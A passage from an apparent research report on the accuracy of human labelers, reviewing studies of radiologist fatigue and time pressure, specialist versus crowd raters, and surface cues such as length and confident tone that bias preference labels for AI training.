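The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes two such studies. Hanna and colleagues analyzed more than 2.9 million examinations and found more major discrepancies on longer shifts, at higher volumes and later in a shift. Ruutiainen and colleagues compared preliminary and final readings of 8,062 images by ten trainees who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. In the last two hours, 2 percent of reports contained a major discrepancy, compared with 1 percent earlier. Fatigue explains the timing of these errors better than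 haste does, unless the readers also sped up toward the end.

A daily count can mislead in the same way. Iannessi and colleagues cite evidence that errors rise significantly when a radiologist reads more than 20 scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis in a day. They also surveyed 35 radiologists in the south of France, 80 percent of whom read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift. That is less than 12 minutes per scan, which can still be slower than the normal pace in New Jersey. A radiologist can therefore read more than 20 scans a day without rushing. The threshold may reflect accumulated work more than speed, which makes it a weak basis for a legal cap on reading speed.

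Hospitals face the same throughput pressure as data vendors. In *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours*, Bruls and Kwee (2020) found that the on-call workload at a large Dutch hospital, weighted for the time and complexity of each examination, rose by 297 percent between 2006 and 2020, while the number of radiologists on call stayed the same. They did not measure errors, so their data do not show whether the added workload affected quality.

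*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives both the volume and the hourly pace of work for 14 junior radiologists, who wrote 8,338 emergency reports at a Shanghai hospital. Senior colleagues corrected any mistakes that could affect treatment. Night shifts averaged 243 reports over 12 hours and day shifts averaged 209 over eight, so the hourly load was lower at night, at 20.2 reports compared with 26.1.

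The seniors corrected 21.9 percent of reports at night and 25.1 percent by day, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The closing summary of the article nevertheless calls the night rate significantly lower. What the data do support is that the night shift was not measurably worse, despite the hour. Splitting each shift in two gives a more detailed picture:

| Period | Reports per hour | Reports corrected |
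|---|---|---|
| 8:00 to 10:59 | 30.3 | 28.9% |
| 11:00 to 15:59 | 23.6 | 22.2% |
| 20:00 to 1:59 | 30.1 | 22.9% |
| 2:00 to 7:59 | 10.3 | 19.0% |

Within each shift, the slower period had fewer corrections, as one would expect if haste causes errors. But correction rates in the morning and the early night differed by six points, even though the pace was almost the same. After 2:00 a.m. the radiologists had 5.8 minutes per report, compared with 2.5 minutes in the later part of the day shift, yet the seniors' correction rate was only about three points lower. Pace is at most part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues suggest that fewer interruptions at night may have helped, and so may the 24 hours of rest before each night shift.

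The correction rate also depends on how carefully the seniors checked. They worked long shifts too, and if they became less careful as they tired, corrections would fall even if the juniors made just as many mistakes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. AI vendors that rely on senior reviewers face the same problem, because a falling rejection rate late in the day can mean better labels or weaker checking.

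### Readers who set their own pace

The largest body of evidence against a simple link between speed and error comes from breast screening in England, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35. Laboratory research on tasks such as watching radar screens had suggested that attention fades after about half an hour. If that happened in screening, both readers would be least alert for the same women, those at the end of the batch. The CO-OPS trial tested a remedy in which one reader worked through the batch in reverse order.

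Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) found in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* that reading order made no difference to cancer detection. Across 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 centers, readers found cancer in 0.88 percent of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87 percent when they used the same order. A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial could have missed a decline that sets in later. The trial also didn't control how quickly anyone read.

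Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) later analyzed the trial's time stamps in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, following readers through sessions of up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. The time readers spent per woman fell by a quarter, from 73.7 seconds at the start to 55.1 seconds by the 200th. The share of cancers they caught did not measurably change. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.

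These data are observational, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues ruled out some alternative explanations. In half of the trial, the two readers read the same women's cases in opposite orders, and both sped up and recalled fewer women as they went on, so easier cases at the end of a session can't explain the pattern. The pattern also held among sessions of similar length, so it didn't arise just because faster readers chose to work longer.

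These readers were probably on the flat part of the speed-accuracy curve. They were also very practiced, since the screening program requires each of them to examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that experts can sometimes tell whether an image contains an abnormality within a quarter of a second, before searching it in detail. For such readers, accuracy starts well above chance and rises quickly with time. A pharmacist reading a page of advice can't detect errors this way, because a wrong dose in the fourth paragraph doesn't change how the page looks at a glance.

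Radiologists who already read quickly may miss more cancers when they speed up further. In a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, readers also sped up as they worked. Over the first 100 cases, false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 women, but detected cancers also fell by 0.2 per 1,000, or 5 percent. Using a model, the Norwegian researchers attributed 17 percent of the lost detections to faster reading. Readers in Norway spent less time on each case than those in England, so speeding up may have reduced their cancer detection more. The two countries also differ in their populations and in how often they screen, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

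Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the readers became stricter about what counts as suspicious as a session went on. In England, readers recall many women with only faint signs of cancer, so a stricter standard misses few extra cancers, but in Norway it may miss more. In AI training data, a similar shift would be a shared error, because raters would all become less willing to flag a dangerous claim as they sped up.

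None of these readers had a time limit on each case, so they could slow down for a worrying image and make up the time on clear ones. The breast screening results therefore show that experts can work faster without losing accuracy when they choose where to save time, but they are little evidence of what happens when a vendor sets a fixed limit per item.

When people choose their own pace, research on speed and errors has another problem, because they spend longer on hard cases and also make more mistakes on them. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study that compared reports with and without discrepancies. Average reporting times were 25.8 and 25.0 minutes respectively for CT scans, and 1.2 and 1.0 minutes for X-rays. Neither difference was significant, and the samples contained only 27 and 30 examinations. Even with thousands of reports,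 equal times wouldn't prove that haste is harmless, because 25 minutes can be enough for an easy scan but too little for a difficult one that needs 40.

### Faster labels on tweets and stories

Research on text labeling has the same difficulty. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mainly as positive, negative or neutral. All three were native speakers who studied African languages, so they were qualified for the task. They completed a training round and then seven batches of about 500 tweets over roughly ten weeks.

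The median time between one label and the next fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. The students' agreement also fell, from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. (This version of kappa calculates chance agreement from the number of available labels alone.) But the two changes happened at different times. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement dropped most between the fourth and fifth, from 0.82 to 0.64, after the pace had leveled off. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed on as on tweets they agreed on.

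A tweet is short, and a native speaker can probably grasp its tone in a few seconds. At 9 seconds per tweet the students may still have had enough time, which would explain why speeding up early on did so little harm. The fall in agreement seems to have had other causes. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, a sign that they had stopped considering each tweet separately. The fifth batch also coincided with the end of an academic quarter, when assignments and tests pile up.

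Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students had labeled a tweet. When all three did so within a minute, kappa was 0.98, and when they were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. The researchers suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and a similar sense of where to draw the line. The students may also have been sitting in the same room and talking. The software hid their labels from each other, but all three labeled a tweet within the same minute 901 times, which would be an odd coincidence if they were working separately. If they did confer, that partly explains the high early agreement, and the later decline began when they stopped.

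The timing is good evidence that speed did not cause the sudden drop in the fifth batch. But the researchers measured agreement, not accuracy, so the faster labels may still have been wrong more often.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a task closer to preference labeling. Seven English and psychology students compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories, making six choices about each pair. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The fastest was an English major and professional reader. Reading two stories of about 450 words each in 108 seconds requires a pace of 500 words a minute, with no time left for the six choices.

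The researchers kept this reader's labels, partly because removing them changed the overall results by only 2 to 4 percentage points, about as much as removing some of the slower readers. That small change suggests the reader had little influence on the totals, but it is weak evidence of whether they read carefully. The seven readers agreed barely more often than chance, and there is no correct answer to which story is more moving, so careless labels would be hard to tell from sincere ones. Medical and legal items are better for studying the effects of haste because their labels can at least be checked against the facts.

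### Telling haste from fatigue

Haste and fatigue can lower quality by the same amount but need different remedies. A hurried rater needs more time for the current item, while a tired one needs a break or a shorter shift and may not benefit from more time per item. The New Jersey experiment is the clearest evidence on haste because each radiologist read only 24 scans in it, at two set speeds. The trainees' results from the last two hours of long shifts mostly reflect fatigue. In England, readers got faster over long sessions without missing more cancers, so neither a moderate gain in speed nor a long session is harmful in itself.

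Time pressure and long sessions may be worse together than either is alone. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an experiment in which 22 airport baggage screeners got worse at detecting simulated threats over time at high workloads, but showed little sign of decline at low and medium ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* covers a reanalysis of five sets of readings, in which the largest late decline came with a set of 100 chest CT scans. Only that set was described as having a time limit on each case, but it also had the most cases and the most images per case, so the limit may not have caused the decline.

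An hourly or daily quota can reduce an AI rater's accuracy less than a timer that ends each task, because the rater can spend less time on easy items and more on hard ones. Suppose the pharmacist from the earlier table has four minutes for one easy and one hard item. With a two-minute limit on each, accuracy is 98 percent on the easy item and 77 percent on the hard one. If the pharmacist instead spends one minute on the easy item and three on the hard one, accuracy is 97 and 83 percent. The vendor gets the same number of labels per hour either way.

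The same reasoning applies to the deadlines at Google's contractors. Three minutes may be plenty for a pharmacist to confirm a standard dose of lisinopril, but it is unlikely to be enough for an oncologist to check a page about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. A deadline harms a specialist's label when it is shorter than the item requires and the specialist can't find the extra time elsewhere. The risk is greatest when the deciding detail is easy to overlook and the wrong response looks better at first.

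Vendors could find out whether fatigue or the time limit is lowering accuracy by giving raters gold items at different points in a shift and under different time limits, assigned at random. If accuracy falls over the shift under the same limit, the raters are probably tiring. If it is lower under the shorter limit from the first item onward, the limit is too short. Comparing raters' fast labels with their slow ones won't show which it is, because raters choose to spend longer on items they find difficult.

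## How much accuracy is lost when the rater is not a specialist

A vendor that runs short of pharmacists can keep the time limit and give the warfarin question to someone else. How much accuracy is lost depends on how much the substitute knows about the subject. A hospital doctor who prescribes warfarin every week knows a lot about it, a tax lawyer probably knows little, and the knowledge of a crowd worker hired without any check is unknown. Most studies that compare specialists with non-specialists set no time limit, so deadlines rarely explain the gaps they find. But few recorded how long people took, so a gap attributed to expertise may partly come from specialists working more carefully.

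### General radiologists and subspecialists

Some hospitals have a radiologist who specializes in one part of the body, or in children, reread scans that a colleague has already reported on. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, reviewed 46 studies of second readings, 17 of which used a subspecialist as the second reader. The results of those 17 vary enormously, as a selection shows:

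| Scans reread by a subspecialist | Number | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency head CT | 1,081 | 0.4% |
| X-rays of children's arms and legs | 3,865 | 2.7% |
| CT and MRI in neuroradiology | 4,534 | 7.7% |
| Scans referred to a children's hospital | 773 | 22% |
| CT for pancreatic cancer | 53 | 32% |
| CT and MRI for head and neck cancer | 136 | 41% |

Some studies count only differences that matter for treatment, while others count any change in the interpretation. The studies also cover different kinds of patients. People whose scans reach a cancer center or a children's hospital tend to have complicated conditions, which give a general radiologist more chances to make a mistake.

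Lack of specialist knowledge probably doesn't explain all of the 7.7 percent in the table, because neuroradiologists also disagree with each other. When neuroradiologists at one institution reread 1,000 of each other's cases, they found clinically significant discrepancies in 2 percent.

Geijer and Geijer also warn that the subspecialist usually served as the reference standard, so any disagreement counted against the first reader. Two studies checked some of the disputes against a later diagnosis and found that the subspecialist's reading was more accurate in 84 percent of the neuroradiology cases and 90 percent of the children's cases. This is good evidence that subspecialists have an advantage, but the first reader was not mistaken in the remaining 16 and 10 percent. The discrepancy rate also depends on who reviews the reports. In a study of after-hours body CT, core members of the abdominal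 imaging division found major discrepancies in 4.4 percent of the reports they checked, while less specialized members found them in 2.0 percent.

### Small lesions in the retina

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared how general ophthalmologists and retina specialists grade retinal damage from diabetes. Doctors grade this damage in photographs on a five-step scale from none to proliferative, the most severe. Three doctors from each group independently graded the same 1,813 usable photographs. The retina specialists then discussed every image they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus, which became the trusted answer.

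| Graders | Moderate or worse cases caught | Milder or healthy images cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists, individually | 75–76% | 98–99% |
| Retina specialists, individually | 74–82% | 99% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Majority of three retina specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |

On average, an individual retina specialist caught only about 1.5 percentage points more of the cases than an individual ophthalmologist, and the comparison favors the specialists because they helped set the trusted answer. Discussion made a much bigger difference than the extra training. Working alone, each specialist missed 18 to 26 percent of the cases that the three later agreed on. The specialists said afterward that they had been more precise in these discussions than doctors usually are in everyday practice.

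The ophthalmologists' majority vote differed from the consensus on 193 images, and a retina specialist recorded the likely reason for each. The most common, at 36 percent, was a missed microaneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel that is among the smallest features on the grading scale. In a photograph shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, a microaneurysm may cover one pixel or less. Another 20 percent were about whether a mark was a lesion or an artifact, such as dust on the lens, and 16 percent were about whether a lesion was a microaneurysm or a hemorrhage.

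Any ophthalmologist knows what a microaneurysm is. Those who missed one mostly failed to notice it, which is also the most common kind of error in radiology, and retina specialists working alone missed many too. Telling dust from disease, or one small red dot from another, depends more on having seen many such images. A label buyer may therefore gain less by paying for a narrower specialty than by having the available specialists discuss their disagreements.

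### Trainees, emergency doctors and students

In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (2023), Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues had two senior musculoskeletal radiologists review 506 reports by radiology specialists and 500 by residents, who are still in training. On evening and night shifts, the specialists read about 93 percent of X-rays correctly and the residents about 87 percent. Over the whole day, specialists missed a finding in 5.7 percent of X-rays and residents in 7.6 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

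That doesn't show that the two groups are equally good. With about 500 reports each, the data are compatible with a miss rate for residents anywhere from about 1 percentage point below the specialists' to 5 points above it. The groups also read different X-rays, and the specialists had more of the subtle ones, so the overall gap looks smaller than it would if both had read the same X-rays. Specialists missed findings in 33 percent of the X-rays with subtle findings, and residents in 51 percent. For obvious findings, the figures were 4.9 and 8.4 percent. Only 103 X-rays had subtle findings, so the 18-point gap may be partly chance, but one would expect training to matter for such findings.

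Emergency physicians are further from the specialty, since they read X-rays every day but are not radiologists. In *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department*, their readings differed from the radiologists' in 1,044 of 16,111 cases, or 6.5 percent. About three quarters of these discrepancies needed no action, and about 2 percent were major. Geijer and Geijer cite two studies in which radiologists disagreed with each other on 3 to 9 percent of general X-rays. On routine images, then, the accuracy lost by using a doctor from a neighboring field is hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement among specialists.

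In radiology, less experienced raters fall furthest behind specialists when the finding is hard to see. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian et al., 2019) describes a study in which senior radiologists and advanced residents found low-contrast lesions on CT better than junior residents did, while all groups did about equally well on high-contrast ones. *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs* (Multusch, Hansen et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern in labels meant for training AI. Medical students, junior radiologists and senior radiologists outlined structures on 53 chest X-rays, and the researchers scored each outline's overlap with a consensus outline from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). Students averaged 0.52 and seniors 0.63 on the cloudy patches that pneumonia causes. The groups differed much less on the lungs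 and heart, which have clearer edges.

Seniority didn't always improve accuracy. More experienced raters drew slightly worse outlines of a catheter, a thin tube in a vein, and Multusch and colleagues suspect that senior radiologists found the task too dull to do carefully. A vendor that sends simple items to its most expensive experts could be paying more for slightly worse labels.

A general doctor comparing two AI answers about chemotherapy is in roughly the same position as the ophthalmologists. The doctor knows the vocabulary and will catch an absurd dose, but may miss an outdated drug combination. Every reader in these studies, however, had a short list of possible findings to look for. An AI answer can be wrong in any sentence and in ways that nobody has listed, so non-specialists rating AI answers probably lose more accuracy than these studies found.

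### Reading reports near one's own field

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026) studied a task much closer to preference labeling. The researchers hired five experts on Upwork, a freelance platform, to compare research reports that AI systems had written in answer to scientific questions. In one condition, four of them, all computer scientists, judged reports on existing questions within or near their fields. In the other, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately, often from their own research, and judged the reports on those. The experts spent about 90 minutes on each set of three reports, which gave them time to read without skimming.

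Hwang and colleagues had no answer key, so they measured how often the experts agreed with an AI judge that scored the same reports. The experts' overall preferences matched the judge's scores in 65 percent of pairs near their fields, but only 57 percent on their own topics. With 60 and 75 pairs, that difference could easily be chance, and on one measure, spotting irrelevant paragraphs, agreement was higher on the experts' own topics.

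In a more informative follow-up, the researchers showed the experts cases where the AI judge had disagreed with them about whether a paragraph was relevant, along with its reasoning. The experts could keep their answer, switch to the judge's, or accept the judge's as a reasonable alternative. They kept their answer in 15 to 17 percent of cases, whether the question was on their own topic or merely near their field. On their own topics, they tended to accept the AI's answer as a reasonable alternative, but on nearby questions they switched to it significantly more often. The AI may have been right in some of those cases. Still, the experts were easier to persuade when they knew less, and people who rate AI answers read persuasive explanations all day.

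This study still does not quite measure the accuracy lost when raters work outside their specialty. The experts sorted the existing questions by how well they knew the subject, and Hwang and colleagues discarded any that an expert had marked as outside their field. At GlobalLogic, raters could no longer skip such questions after December 2024.

### Far from the subject

An experiment to isolate the effect of matching raters to their specialty would give capable people plenty of time and full access to the web, then ask them questions with known answers from outside their fields. Specialists would answer the same questions as a control group. If the outsiders still did much worse, neither haste, laziness nor a lack of general ability could explain the gap. Comparing crowd workers with professors can't separate these causes, because the two groups differ in pay, motivation and education as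 well as in knowledge of the subject.

General ability may help less than one would hope when raters work outside their specialty. Waite and colleagues describe experiments in which radiologists did no better than laypeople at searching the crowded drawings of the *Where's Waldo?* children's books. Their years of practice at finding faint nodules did not carry over to the drawings. A physicist who rates answers about medicines may have a similar problem, although the habit of checking sources probably transfers better than a trained eye.

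In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants with no medical training couldn't tell AI-written responses from doctors' responses. They rated even low-accuracy AI responses about as highly as the doctors', including for validity, trustworthiness and completeness, and were willing to act on inaccurate advice. On items like these, their ratings carry almost no information about which response is correct.

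Paid raters might do better, since they have instructions and often a search engine. But the study used fluent answers whose mistakes aren't obvious, which is the kind of material preference labelers rate, so it is more relevant than any of the X-ray studies. An average rating can't show whether laypeople merely guess on such items or lean toward the wrong response.

### When crowds match experts

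Much of the optimism about cheap labels goes back to *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008), which collected ten labels per item for five language tasks on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions and, on a separate scale, for how positive or negative they were overall. Six experts had already rated the same headlines.

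Snow and colleagues measured quality by how closely a person's ratings tracked the average of the other experts', using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match. Across the six emotions, a single expert scored 0.58 and a single crowd worker 0.42. They then averaged the ratings of two workers, three workers and so on, and looked for the point at which the average did as well as one expert. Across all seven ratings it took four workers, but the number depended heavily on the emotion:

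| Rating | One expert | One worker | Workers needed to equal one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.44 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.34 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.20 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.42 | more than 10 |

At 3,500 labels per dollar, even using nine workers was cheap. In another task, workers chose which of three meanings "president" had in a sentence. Their majority vote differed from the answer key on only one of 177 examples, and in that case the key was wrong.

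The four-to-one ratio is easy to misuse. It compares an average of several workers with a single expert, although averaging several experts would improve their score too. More importantly, Snow and colleagues picked tasks that they expected non-experts to find natural and easy to learn. Any adult who reads English has had years of practice recognizing an angry headline, so the workers had the knowledge they needed even without credentials, and were hardly out-of-field raters. Averaging the answers of four people who have never heard of warfarin would not supply a pharmacist's knowledge of it.

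Newer results are worse for crowd workers, even on tasks that need little specialist knowledge. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 14 classification tasks from political science, such as deciding whether a text is about fiscal policy, and wrote a codebook of definitions and rules for each. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science or public policy, labeled the texts, as did 165 crowd workers and 13 language models. The crowd workers consistently agreed with the researchers less than recent language models did. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that crowd workers have less incentive to pay attention.

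For two of the tasks, specialists also labeled some of the texts. As far as the researchers could tell, the students disagreed with the specialists no more than they disagreed with each other. A codebook can evidently replace much of a specialist's knowledge if the rater applies it carefully, but not if the codebook is vague. On one task, the students' chance-corrected agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 after they clarified the rules, although they were relabeling the same texts with rules they had written themselves. A pharmacist's rubric could help a lay rater in the same way, provided the pharmacist foresaw the mistake in the response.

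### Crowds that learn one medical task

One of the strongest crowd results in medicine comes from Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*. The crowd classified short ultrasound clips as showing no B-lines, separate B-lines or merged ones. B-lines are bright vertical streaks that indicate congestion in the lung. On 198 test clips, the crowd's combined label matched the consensus of six experts 87.9 percent of the time. The experts individually averaged 85.0 percent, even though their own votes had helped form the consensus. When the researchers compared each expert with the consensus of the other five, the experts' average fell to 80.8 percent, significantly below the crowd's 87.4 percent.

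The crowd needed both a filter and a vote to equal the experts, since individual users leveled off at about 80 percent accuracy after 75 test clips. The users competed for cash prizes in a phone app, where they could study tutorial cases and, on many clips, saw the correct label immediately after answering. The app tracked each user's accuracy over the last 50 clips with known answers and discarded any label given while that accuracy was below 80 percent. It kept 34,363 of 99,238 labels, from 114 of 426 users. Each test clip ended up with about 41 usable labels on average, though seven would have been nearly as good.

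The crowd was also only partly lay. Of the 114 users whose labels counted, 53 percent reported medical experience, and they supplied about 65 percent of the usable labels.

The headline figure also depends on the mix of clips. Seventy percent of the test clips had no B-lines, so someone who always answered "none" would have scored 70 percent. The crowd was right on 99 percent of the clips without B-lines, compared with 92 percent for individual experts. On clips with separate B-lines, the subtler kind of abnormality, the crowd was right only 50 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the experts. There were only 36 such clips, so that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.09). If all three categories count equally, the crowd scores 76 percent and the average expert 78 percent.

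A less selective crowd also raised many false alarms. In *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*, Mechanical Turk workers graded photographs of retinas after a short training exercise. Their sensitivity was 87 percent, but they correctly cleared only 71 percent of normal images (their specificity). The ophthalmologists in Krause and colleagues' study had a specificity of at least 97 percent, although they graded different images on a different task.

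The ultrasound crowd did well because its members answered the same question about hundreds of similar clips and quickly found out when they were wrong. In preference labeling, a rater may see a question about warfarin, then one about tenancy law, then one about black mold, and rarely learns the right answer. A vendor could recreate the ultrasound setup for a narrow, repetitive topic such as common drug interactions, but not for the full range of questions users ask.

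### What decides the size of the loss

An out-of-field rater can make up for missing knowledge when a search can settle the question. A rater who thinks to look up warfarin together with ibuprofen will quickly find the bleeding warning. As an invented example, suppose such a rater learns nothing useful in the first minute and then improves along the speed-accuracy curve used earlier for the pharmacist, with a τ of two minutes and a ceiling of 95 percent. After 40 seconds the rater is still guessing, but accuracy reaches 85 percent after four minutes and 94 percent after eight. If the question instead depends on clinical judgment, and searching raises the ceiling only to 60 percent, accuracy is 58 percent after four minutes and 60 percent after eight. Vendors can therefore use extra time to make up for missing expertise on searchable questions, but paying for that time is a waste on questions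 of clinical judgment. A tight deadline does the most harm to out-of-field raters on the items they could have handled with more time.

Items also differ in how plainly they show what the rater needs to judge. *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* (2026) suggests that crowds may do as well as experts when a text states the answer outright, as when a medical report says that one condition caused another. An expert is more likely to be necessary when the reader has to infer the answer. The scans follow a similar pattern, with small losses in accuracy on obvious fractures and clear outlines and larger ones on faint lesions. Errors in AI answers can be hard to see because the writing is polished whether or not the content is right. If an answer fails to lower a dose for a patient with kidney disease, no sentence in it looks suspicious, and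 only a rater who expects the adjustment will notice that it is missing.

Finally, the loss of accuracy depends partly on whether raters realize that they don't know enough to judge an item. Those who do can search, ask a colleague, decline the item, or at least mark the label as a guess. Raters who don't realize it will submit a confident label that looks just like a specialist's. Fluent answers make this more likely, because a reader who understands every sentence can easily feel able to judge the whole. A skip option therefore helps only when raters recognize the problem, and a vendor needs some other check, such as gold items in each subject, to catch the remaining mistakes.

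## Whether non-specialists' errors point the same way

Suppose a tax lawyer, a biologist and a physicist all get the warfarin item, and none of them knows the answer. According to the surface-cue hypothesis, all three will tend to pick response B because it is longer and sounds more confident. Raters who can't judge correctness rely on visible cues like these, and because they all see the same cues, they make the same errors.

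Non-specialist raters' errors point the same way only if most of the raters turn to the same cue and read it the same way. Ignorance alone isn't enough, because they could also guess at random.

Average accuracy can't show whether non-specialists' errors point the same way. Suppose lay raters pick the more polished response 70 percent of the time, regardless of its content, and the polished response is wrong in half of all pairs. They will be wrong on 70 percent of the pairs where the wrong response is more polished and on 30 percent of the rest. Overall they are wrong half the time, the same as if they guessed at random. Researchers can detect the bias only by comparing error rates between these two groups of pairs. Few studies do this, so most of the evidence is indirect.

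### Translations by people and by machines

In 2018, machine translation researchers claimed that a system translated Chinese news into English as well as a person. According to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), they had found no significant difference between ratings of the system's output and ratings of a professional translation, but the raters were bilingual crowd workers.

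In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professionals re-rate translations from a 2020 competition. For each of two language pairs, they used ten translations of the same texts. People wrote three of the English-to-German translations and two of the Chinese-to-English ones. Six professional translators for each language pair marked every error and its severity. Another six scored each passage from 0 to 6, as did crowd workers.

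With both methods, the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The crowd workers ranked the three human translations into German first, second and fifth, and the two into English second and seventh.

Random error may explain part of the difference. The crowd's average scores for the ten English versions all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, and the human translation in seventh place was only 0.08 points behind the machine translation in first. With gaps that small, a version can move several places by chance.

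One of the German translations is better evidence of a shared leaning. Linguists had paraphrased it, changing the words and sentence structure as much as they could. Crowd workers ranked it below two machine translations, while professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favor literal translations, which are easier to rate. However, the competition's own raters for German, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked the paraphrase last of the ten, so laypeople are evidently not the only ones who favor literal translations.

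### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of a confident tone directly in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave language models hidden instructions to write how-to guides, news summaries and product descriptions either cautiously or with authority. Crowd workers, who were told to check Google or Wikipedia, marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers then carefully checked a subset themselves.

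| Tone of the response | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, the researchers found more errors and the crowd found fewer. At these rates, even if every error the crowd marked was real, the crowd caught at most about 9 percent of the errors in assertive responses and at most 57 percent in cautious ones. Raters who didn't bother to check would have missed a similar share in both.

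The researchers' own figures are less reliable than they appear because they come from about 60 responses of each kind, excluding refusals. The percentages therefore represent roughly 14 errors in assertive responses and 6 in cautious ones. The researchers also knew what they were testing, which could have influenced their judgments. Haste may have contributed to the errors the crowd workers missed. The workers earned 60 pence per pair and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes, including any searching.

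Complex language had no such effect. The crowd found errors in 5.1 percent of simply worded responses and 4.4 percent of complex ones, which is not a significant difference. The researchers, too, found somewhat fewer errors in the complex responses. The hypothesis therefore holds for some surface cues and not for others, so each cue needs a separate test.

In a companion experiment, the crowd workers' chance-corrected agreement about factual errors was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues call good. But raters who rarely find an error will mostly agree that there isn't one, so a figure like this should give a vendor little reassurance.

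### Long answers with false content

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, came closer to separating the effect of polish from the effect of accuracy. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 different ways, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English, and corrected the answers by hand. On Mechanical Turk, 377 workers compared 5,280 pairs of answers. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged 200 of these pairs.

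The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. An answer rated 100 points higher than another should win about 64 percent of the comparisons between them.

| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Degree holders |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
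| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

These ratings imply that the crowd would prefer a long answer full of major errors to a short correct one 58 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the degree holders. Random error can't easily produce this reversal, because it pulls ratings closer together without changing their order.

Both groups favored longer answers by similar amounts. Among correct answers, the longer version scored 121 points higher with the crowd and 133 points higher with the degree holders. The groups differed much more on correctness. Among long answers, being correct added 66 points with the crowd and 270 with the degree holders, so only the degree holders gave correctness more weight than length.

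This experiment is weaker evidence about missing knowledge than it might seem, because Wu and Aji deliberately left out questions that required expertise. One of the answers with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress, which any careful reader could see was wrong. The crowd's failure therefore looks more like inattention, although it affected the labels in the way the hypothesis predicts. The degree holders' ratings are also imprecise, because each type of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

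### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The models in these experiments are long out of date. Current models almost always write well, so both responses in a pair now tend to have surface cues, which could weaken the cues' effect. Good writing could also make the remaining errors harder to see.

Newer studies mostly agree with earlier ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognized fewer errors as chatbots' answers became more plausible and fluent. But plausibility is only partly a surface cue, because an implausible claim is a hint that something is wrong.

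*Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested a cue unrelated to content. People rated the logic of comments, some of which contained fallacies, under labels stating who had written them. Sound comments scored 0.42 points higher than fallacious ones under the label "Human" and 1.29 points higher under "AI+Human". The label changed how well people told good reasoning from bad, but their confidence stayed about the same, so they seem not to have noticed. A vendor can remove this cue by hiding the source of a response, but labelers will still see the response's tone.

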